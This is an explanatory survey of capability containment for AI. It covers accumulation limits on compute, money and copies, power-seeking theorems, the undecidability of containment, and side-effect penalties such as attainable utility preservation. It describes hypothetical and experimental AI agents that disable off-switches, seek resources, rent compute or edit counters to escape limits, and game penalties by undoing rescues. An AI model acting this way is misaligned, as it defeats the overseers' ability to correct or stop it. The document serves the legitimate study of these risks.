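# Limiting the power, data and resources that AI systems can accumulate

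## What it means to limit what an AI system can accumulate

Capability containment is an approach to AI safety that keeps the harm an AI system could do small by limiting the resources, access and abilities the system can gather. Its basic tool is the accumulation limit, a cap on how much of something a system may hold or use, such as computing power, data, money, permissions or copies of itself. The approach is modelled on the handling of dangerous materials. A chemical plant that keeps two tonnes of a toxic gas on site cannot release more than that, even if staff make mistakes or valves fail. Engineers call designing plants on this principle inherently safer design.

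Limiting accumulation matters most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. A chatbot that only answers questions accumulates little, but an agent may be able to open accounts, rent servers and start other agents. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, gives a reason to expect that some agents will do these things without being asked.

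### Wants, walls and quantities

Suppose a company lets an agent order its office supplies. The company can train the agent to pursue the company's goals, which researchers call alignment. It can cut the agent off from everything except one supplier's order form, which is called isolation, or boxing. Or it can limit what the agent can accumulate by giving it an account with $500 in it. Training may fail without anyone noticing, and the agent may find a way out that the box's designers overlooked. The account still limits the loss to $500 in either case, unless the agent can get more money somewhere else. Much of the argument over accumulation limits is about whether agents can get around them in this way.

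The best-known classification of these limits is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom distinguishes motivation selection, which shapes a system's goals, from capability control, which restricts what it can do, and lists four methods of capability control. Boxing confines the system physically and restricts the information that passes in and out. Incentive methods place the system in an environment where behaving well serves the system's own goals, for instance because people reward it. Stunting limits the system's intellect or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware. Tripwires are tests that run on the system, perhaps without its knowledge, and shut it down if they detect signs of danger.

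Of Bostrom's four methods of capability control (boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires), only stunting limits how much a system has. A boxed system may still have an enormous computer inside the box. Incentives leave a system's resources unchanged and try to influence its choices, which makes them close to alignment. Tripwires are a form of monitoring, and a limit can make them more practical because a jump in memory use is easier to detect than a change of intention. Bostrom also recognized that a system with too little stunting may still find a way out, while one with too much is just ordinary software.

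*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce an accident, and defines three related terms. Containment is any measure that keeps an AI from gaining "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world. Confinement is containment that designers build into the system itself, in hardware (such as a metal box that blocks radio signals) or software. Containment can also come from outside, for example from other AIs that police the first one. Takeoff limits restrict an AI's ability to improve itself recursively by building better successors that build better ones in turn.

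Takeoff limits are the closest to accumulation limits. In the fault tree, an AI can take off by using more hardware, developing faster hardware or writing smarter software. A cap on the number of machines addresses only the first route, and a cap on operations per second addresses the first two. Neither addresses smarter software. Barrett and Baum also worry in a footnote that an AI able to reach more hardware than its designers intended could perhaps reach much of the world's hardware all at once. If so, an AI that got past a hardware limit would exceed it by a large margin.

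The text is also inconsistent about when containment fails. According to one sentence, it fails if either the limits on takeoff or the measures that hold a finished superintelligence fail. According to the next, both must fail. The text's own definition requires both, since an AI that never takes off, or that takes off but stays contained, gains no decisive advantage. On that reading, containment works as long as one of the two layers holds.

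### What a limit can bound

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, traces danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence (skill at a task). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. Both are easy to control, and the agenda proposes making other systems safer by limiting at least one of the three properties. Sandboxing, which restricts how an agent can act on the world, limits autonomy. "Unlearning", a kind of training that suppresses dangerous knowledge, limits generality. Using a weaker model for easy tasks limits intelligence.

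A second distinction, drawn in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), is between inherent capabilities, which lie in the model, and extrinsic ones, which the model acquires through outside tools. More training data and computing power raise the risk from inherent capabilities, while stronger and better-connected tools raise the risk from extrinsic ones. A developer who caps training but gives the model an administrator's password has therefore done little to limit what it can do.

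The table gives an invented example for each of the main things a limit can bound.

| What the limit bounds | Example of a rule | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Stock |
| Running compute | The system may perform at most 10¹⁷ operations per second | Rate |
| Memory | An agent may keep 10 megabytes of notes between tasks | Stock |
| Data | The training set may contain no laboratory protocols for pathogens | Exclusion |
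| Permissions | An agent may read a database but may not delete from it | List |
| Money | An agent may spend $100 a day | Rate |
| Copies | An agent may run at most five copies of itself at once | Stock |
| Capability level | No laboratory may build a model that scores above an agreed mark | Level |

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A machine's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). A machine that runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s needs a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, while a thousand such machines need about 12 days. A cap on the speed of each machine therefore does very little to limit total compute unless another rule limits the number of machines or the total itself.

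The same difference between a stock and a rate applies to money. If an AI system has a balance of $500, it can lose at most $500. With an allowance of $100 a day, it can spend $36,500 in a year, but people who check the account have time to notice that something is wrong.

People use the word "limit" for both thresholds and caps. A threshold is a quantity above which extra duties apply, such as testing or reporting, but it doesn't by itself stop a system from growing. For example, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates the risk from a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and the rating guides which safeguards the company applies. A cap is a quantity that nobody may exceed. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something between the two, a cap with a procedure for raising it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits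 on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on limits to how smart AI gets, and would need safeguards in place before each step up.

Enforcing a cap on compute also requires a way to measure its use. Bengio and colleagues describe hardware that could attest to outsiders who is running what, where and with how much compute, without exposing the program itself. Making such hardware efficient and fitting it into existing data centres remain research problems.

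### Two senses of "intrinsic"

A safeguard is intrinsic when it lies in the system itself, either because the system lacks the means to do harm or because its developers have trained it to show restraint. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that rests on an "inability argument", which holds that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. The developer breaks that claim into a set of capability red lines and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them. That evidence has to come from tests, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). A developer can also claim that a system capable of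 harm is safe because training has taught it to refuse harmful requests.

A model trained to refuse a request still has the ability to fulfil it, and a cleverly worded prompt can bring that ability out. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in production. A claim that a system is unable to do something fails if the tests missed an ability, or if somebody later supplies the missing piece through tools or further training. But inability does not depend on the system's cooperation, so it better fits the phrase "intrinsic safeguard", meaning a safeguard that works because the system lacks the means to do harm.

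An AI system can also be dangerous because of its own properties. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) separates the system from its operator and context, and discusses such properties, including power-seeking. Limiting accumulation doesn't change these properties, but it reduces the power, data and resources that a system with them can use.

### Artificial stupidity

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) was an early attempt to put numbers on stunting. It proposed that developers keep an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the breadth of human ability) at or below human level by imposing limits like those of the human brain. The term "artificial stupidity" comes from chatbots and video games, whose programmers already insert typing errors or make an enemy miss the first shot for the sake of users and players. A shorter version, *Artificial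 Stupidity* (2020), by the same authors, keeps most of the figures.

"Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity" puts the brain's storage capacity at no more than 10¹⁵ bits, counting one bit for each synapse. It argues that an AGI should get far less, because it may store information more compactly than people do. It cites Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that 10⁷ bits, or 10 Mb, would be a practicable capacity for a machine that passes as human in conversation. It calls anything above 10 Gb unsafe because the system could then store English Wikipedia, although it gives the compressed encyclopedia's size as 12 Gb. Processing speed would stay below 10¹⁷ operations per second, Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain. Short-term memory would hold two or three pointers to stored items, in keeping with the psychologist George Miller's finding that people hold about seven items in mind,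 plus or minus two. The system would also wait before acting on what it sees, as the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image.

The 2018 paper adds limits in software. The AGI could not rewrite its own code or erase its logs, and it would have human biases such as the planning fallacy, which would spoil any plan for a takeover.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy raise most of the objections themselves. Evolution did not necessarily make the brain's methods efficient, so a better-designed machine might outthink a person using fewer operations. They conclude that limiting operations alone is insufficient. A hardware limit also does little if the system can buy computing power online. In their 2018 paper, they concede that a ban on self-improvement may be very hard to enforce and may conflict with corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it. They also concede that general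 intelligence may be impossible under such tight constraints, that the design assumes the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks, and that it offers no route to a safe superintelligence.

In answer to one further worry, they argue that an AGI of merely human intelligence could not talk people into changing its code. This argument is weak, because human fraudsters talk people into comparable things every day.

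The bigger problem is that the limits are based on the hardware of the human brain, which is why *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) classes the approach as "substrate-dependent". Brain anatomy is a poor guide to which machines are dangerous. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, which is 800 times the 10 Gb ceiling and 800,000 times Turing's figure, and companies offer models of that size today. This ceiling would have ruled out almost every useful language model, including harmless ones. In a more modest modern version of the idea, Bengio and colleagues suggest matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of the job. They also note that queries that are each safe can be unsafe in combination, so limiting each request separately may not limit what a user gets out of all of them.

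### Whether containment comes before alignment

A developer that adopts such limits alone gives an advantage to every rival that does not. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, considers this a central difficulty but still argues that containment must come first.

Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), which reported a call for governments to license powerful AI, noted that "containment" once described American policy toward the Soviet Union and now mostly brings nuclear power to mind. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) defines the word broadly, as "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms" that constrain technology, and prefers the image of guardrails to that of a sealed box. He assesses how containable a technology is by whether it has one use or many, whether it is physical or digital, whether its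 price is falling, and whether it can run without oversight. AI is hard to contain by nearly all of these criteria. The exception is its dependence on chips, which require specialised and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge.

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) argues for containing AI systems before aligning them. Containing a system means securing and controlling it, while aligning it means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. LatestLY reported in January 2026 that Suleyman wanted the industry to put containment ahead of full alignment. In a post quoted in the article *Microsoft AI CEO*, he wrote that without containment first, alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely." Presumably this is because alignment works on a system's dispositions, which developers cannot yet verify with confidence. If alignment fails, only a restriction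 on what the system can do will prevent harm, so the restriction has to be in place beforehand. Suleyman favours systems built for particular domains, such as medical diagnosis, with real restrictions on their autonomy.

By December 2026 Suleyman had added a stricter condition. He told Axios, "If we can't align it we should not build it," according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) describes the demand as covering models that companies cannot align or control. On this view, containment is still the first step, but it is no longer enough.

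Bostrom gives containment a smaller role. In *Superintelligence*, he treats capability control as at best a temporary supplement to motivation selection, because a more intelligent system will find more ways around any restriction. The writer Vernor Vinge had made the same point in a 1993 essay. He imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that over the years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. Suleyman accepts much of this. He admits in the 2023 essay that containment does not look possible on its face, and accepts in the 2025 essay that people would have to contain a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity", with every laboratory and government taking part.

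Vinge's argument is stronger against isolation than against limits on quantity. His prisoner escapes by thinking a million times faster than the guards, and a cap on running compute removes that advantage. But the cap also requires isolation, since a system that reaches the internet may be able to rent more compute. The dispute therefore seems to depend on how capable a system can become before it can defeat its own limits, a level nobody has measured. Below that level, a limit protects people whatever the system's goals, and Suleyman's order makes sense. Above it, the limit lasts only as long as the system doesn't try to defeat it, so safety again depends on alignment, as Bostrom holds.

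## What theory says about power and resources

An agent has a reason to get around a limit only if it has a use for more than the limit allows. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable agent would have such a use. He listed several "basic AI drives", including staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and gathering resources, and argued that they help with a very wide range of goals. Bostrom developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not have benign goals.

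Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof that AI helped to find in November 2026 did not require this, but Minsky's machine had no limit on the resources it could use. Whether a real agent would behave like that machine depends on what the agent is free to take and what it gains by taking it.

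### Taking what is useful

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model splits the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total score.

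Suppose an agent is indifferent to one region, perhaps the one where people live, so that nothing there affects its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan still takes resources from that region if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to extract the resources without a lasting net loss, as with solar panels that generate at least as much energy as it took to make them. The resources must also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. An agent that cares a little about the region will still take them if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Likewise, a penalty for gaining power deters an agent only if it outweighs the gain.

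Their toy example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, whether it is a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. As long as the other regions start with enough 0s, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it leaves at most one 0 and either burns the other bits or sets them to 1. In both kinds of region, anyone who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s loses it.

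Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems are simple, and much of the result comes from the assumptions. In the model, extra resources never do any harm, the agent finds the best plan without error, and it has already predicted any resistance it will meet. An agent that can achieve the best possible result with what it already has doesn't need more, although it may take more anyway because doing so has no downside. Narrow tasks therefore seem safer than open-ended ones, but even an agent with a narrow task can use more resources if it isn't certain of success. For example, an agent that has ordered forty chairs and isn't sure they will arrive can use more money to order another forty.

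### The POWER theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how common such incentives are across all possible goals. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. Each process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and the action taken. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The closer γ is to 1, the more far-sighted the agent. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward.

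Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write V\*(s, γ) for the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state s, and R(s) for the reward of s itself. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average runs over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it cannot change. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without bound as γ approaches 1.

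Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, A, where the agent stays forever. The right path leads to a junction, where the agent can choose to go to B, C or D and stay there. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A very far-sighted agent ignores the one step it spends at the junction and heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4.

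POWER ranks the two paths in the same order. At A the agent has no choices left, so its POWER is the average of one draw, which is 1/2. At the junction it can pick the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. A less patient agent is less likely to go right. It does so if A's reward is less than (1 − γ) times the junction's reward plus γ times the best of B, C and D. With these rewards, the probability of this is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. An agent that looks only one step ahead is equally likely to go either way.

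The theorem doesn't depend on random rewards. Any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the 10 is on the right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then, under some conditions on how outcomes overlap, at least as many reshuffled reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single end state, so agents of this kind tend to avoid it. For the same reason, Pac-Man would avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's score.

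The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, but trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. It also gives every reshuffled reward function equal weight, whereas designers try to choose good ones, as Turner and colleagues point out. Finally, the theorem is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results when they conjecture that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

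Agents do not always tend to choose the action that leads to more POWER. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because POWER averages how much reward an agent can get, while the tendency to choose an action depends on how often that action is optimal.

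### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the game can end with death by a ghost, a cherry or an apple. Suppose the setting assigns 10 points to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, and the procedure chooses death. Swapping death's points with the cherry's makes the procedure choose the cherry, and swapping them with the apple's makes it choose the apple. Every setting that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival. In general, if each setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes has n such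 counterparts, and no two settings share one, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set.

The result covers maximisers and much cruder procedures, including one that picks an ending at random. That breadth is also a weakness, because the random picker keeps Pac-Man alive two times in three without pursuing anything, so "seeking power" here means little more than landing in the larger set. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses death, whatever its setting, because that procedure is not retargetable.

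Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since people can direct a useful method at many tasks. This seems plausible, but developers do not pick settings at random, so counting the possible settings cannot tell us which ones they will pick. Turner and Tadepalli also note that training on a reward does not guarantee an agent that pursues that reward. We therefore need experiments to find out whether real language models take more than they need.

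### Is power worth pursuing?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. The usual argument treats these as one claim, but only the second predicts what an agent will do. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and will probably fail.

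To test it, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. The value she gives each possible outcome is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around the same mean. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings her more resources. But Gallow does find that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later on.

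The bias towards later choices comes from the same arithmetic as the 3/4 in the fork example, since one draw is compared with the best of several. Gallow accepts the arithmetic but denies that the bias amounts to seeking resources or survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more potential choices, so if Sia settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also points out that Sia can be more likely to do something and still be unlikely to do it.

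Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, finds that the theorems from reinforcement learning don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. Gallow thinks the preservation of desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

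*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the fullest reply. Tarsney treats a position as a set of available lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries. The table lists four possible meanings of "wider" and what Tarsney proves under each about an agent with random goals that must choose between the two positions.

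| How the stronger position compares with the weaker | Chance that the agent chooses the stronger one |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the weaker one offers, and others besides | More than 50% |
| It extends the weaker one's range in every direction | 100% |
| It offers every lottery the weaker one offers, and others besides, once the outcomes are relabelled | At least 50% |
| It extends the weaker one's range in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | More than 50% |

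Money, energy and compute fit the second row best because they improve an agent's chances at whatever it attempts, though Tarsney concedes that this takes some idealization. An agent in that situation would also accept a small enough risk to gain the stronger position. This only partly answers Gallow's complaint about costs, because Gallow lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. If every outcome includes how it was reached, two different acts never lead to the same outcome, so the comparisons in the first two rows never apply. How strongly power attracts an agent therefore depends partly on whether the agent minds taking it.

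Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Which position gives the agent more power depends on what it wants. An agent that likes everything except one outcome does better in the first position, where it can always avoid that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where it gets that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time.

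Instrumental convergence predicts power-seeking much more firmly when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, because almost every goal benefits from that ability. Tarsney expects it to predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. A limit that keeps near-absolute power out of reach therefore removes the situation in which the theory most strongly predicts power-seeking. The agent may still have reason to take somewhat more than its allowance, and under the theory it also has a reason to lift the limit itself if it can.

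### Predicting harm

None of these theorems shows what a particular system will do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no general method can determine this by inspecting a program before it runs. The proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case. If one existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, which would make the prediction wrong.

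Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that somebody has built a perfect harm checker, which takes any program and input and reports whether running them will harm people. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I in isolation, where T can hurt nobody.
2. It carries out an instruction that harms people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops, so the checker will report harm exactly when T stops on I. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program.

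The proof shows that every checker fails on some program, but that program may not be one a developer wants to run. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the undecidability of halting doesn't rule out a procedure that answers correctly for some inputs. Engineers already verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but agrees that a program that only plays noughts and crosses is fully verifiable. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way.

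The proof also relies on a demanding definition of containment, under which a control must block a program when there is reason to predict harm and allow it otherwise. The proof does not apply to a more cautious control that blocks everything it cannot certify as safe, but such a control would also block many harmless programs.

### Counting steps and bytes

It is far easier to determine whether a program has used more than N steps. An observer can run any program with a counter attached and stop it when the counter passes N, so the check always finishes. Even the construction in the proof fails if steps are capped at N. An observer can find out in advance whether the combined program will reach the harmful instruction within the cap by running a copy in isolation for N steps.

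Memory works in a similar way. A program confined to a fixed number of bytes can be in only finitely many configurations. If it runs for more steps than there are configurations, without outside input, it must have repeated one, so it will repeat the same cycle for ever and never request more memory. One can therefore predict in principle whether it will exceed its allowance, but this is impractical because even 64 kilobytes of memory allow about 10¹⁵⁷⁸²⁶ configurations. The operating system can enforce the limit without this prediction, by refusing any request that would exceed it.

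Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which they say makes every non-trivial property of a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) undecidable. That wording is too broad, because the theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, not properties such as how many steps it takes on a given input.

So a developer can enforce a limit on quantity without understanding the system or predicting its choices. But the mathematics doesn't provide a safe value for N. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an online essay inspired by the rules that keep stores of uranium from starting a chain reaction, tries to find one. It considers a Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, almost certainly safe on its own, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words wouldn't fit in it, and any of the ten fastest supercomputers almost certainly dangerous.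 Its benchmark for such a supercomputer, 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, is 2.4 trillion times the Commodore's speed, and the essay finds no way to narrow that range. It adds that people can link small machines into a large one, and suggests setting any legal limit at least a thousand times below the level believed to be safe.

A counter also misses any steps that an agent runs on rented servers elsewhere, and an agent that can edit the counter has no limit. The number of steps doesn't indicate how much each one can do. Deleting a company's customer records may take a single command, so a cap on steps protects them only if the agent lacks permission to delete them.

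## Tests of agents penalised for gaining power

A counter on steps or bytes works from outside the agent, which may still have a reason to get around it. Some researchers have tried to remove that reason by writing the limit into the agent's objective. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The designer subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes how much the agent could do, so gaining power lowers the agent's reward.

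### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known penalty of this kind is attainable utility preservation (AUP). *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot whose designer has made a mistake in its reward. If the mistake only sends the robot to the wrong place, the designer can correct the reward and little is lost, but if it makes the robot break expensive equipment, correcting the reward won't undo the damage. Nobody can list every such accident in advance, so AUP penalises any action that changes the robot's ability to pursue other goals.

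It works in four steps:

1. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that need not have anything to do with the task. In the experiments, a computer generated them at random.
2. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most discounted reward it could earn towards that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best.
3. It compares this with Qᵢ(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step.
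4. It adds up the differences, ignoring whether they are gains or losses, and subtracts a scaled version of the total from its reward R.

In symbols,

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where λ sets how severe the penalty is. Because the penalty counts gains as well as losses, a robot that picks up a master key pays for it even if it breaks nothing. AUP therefore limits accumulation as well as damage, and what it tracks is close to the POWER measure described earlier.

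Suppose a crate blocks a robot's way to a goal square. The robot can push the crate down into a corner, where it will stay for ever, or take a route two steps longer and push it sideways. The table gives invented Q-values for three auxiliary goals.

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 10 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
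| Push the crate sideways | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The scale is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.67 × 11/24, or about 0.31, for pushing the crate into the corner and about 0.06 for pushing it sideways. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and a two-step delay reduces this by less than 1% at their discount rate of 0.996. The robot therefore takes the longer route, although nobody programmed it to protect crates.

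The same formula can also stop the robot from doing its job. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the robot can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so all the Q-values drop to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, and the robot receives 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is 0.67, it still earns 0.33, but if λ is above 1, it never finishes.

### Compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a related penalty. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is 1 if the agent is already there, and it shrinks with every step the agent needs to get there. At a discount rate of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty for being in state s, when the agent could have been in a baseline state s′, is the average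 loss of reachability over all |S| states in the world:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

In this form, relative reachability penalises an agent only for making states less reachable. An agent that becomes able to reach more states receives no penalty, so the measure discourages breakage but doesn't limit how much power the agent accumulates.

Both penalties need a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues built small worlds to show how much the choice of baseline matters. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent incurs a penalty when the customer eats the sushi, because that can't be reversed, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is this kind of interference, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents using this baseline scored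 0 with either penalty.

A second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This avoids the interference but produces a different failure, called offsetting. In another of the small worlds, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 here, while one with discounted relative reachability scored 0.

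The third baseline, called stepwise inaction, is the world as it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each effect counts once, when the agent causes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks several steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the agent has to simulate both versions of the world some way into the future. This baseline still works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so a robot driver would not be penalised for spilling it.

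Turner and colleagues compared most of these choices in five gridworlds with a few dozen states each. The agent could see the reward of 1 for completing its task, but not the 2 points deducted if it caused a particular side effect. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary goals. The full version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome.

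| Agent | Crate left out of the corner | Person not bumped | Off-switch left working | Rescued vase not put back | Moving pallet left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, counting losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
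| AUP, no planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the five tests, the off-switch test is the closest to a test of power-seeking. The agent is shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch. A penalty that counts only losses doesn't deter the agent from disabling it, because staying on counts as a gain. Krakovna and colleagues found the same when they compared outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, but they noted that penalising gains can hinder useful changes.

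AUP without planning fails because it compares disabling the switch now with waiting only one step. Suppose staying on is the only auxiliary goal and earns 1 point per step, which adds up to 250 at a discount rate of 0.996. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so Turner and colleagues calculate that disabling it now brings a penalty of only 1. After scaling, that is about 0.003, far less than the 0.33 the agent gets for reaching its main goal. A planner that looks further ahead compares 250 with 0, so its scaled penalty is about 0.67 and it leaves the switch alone.

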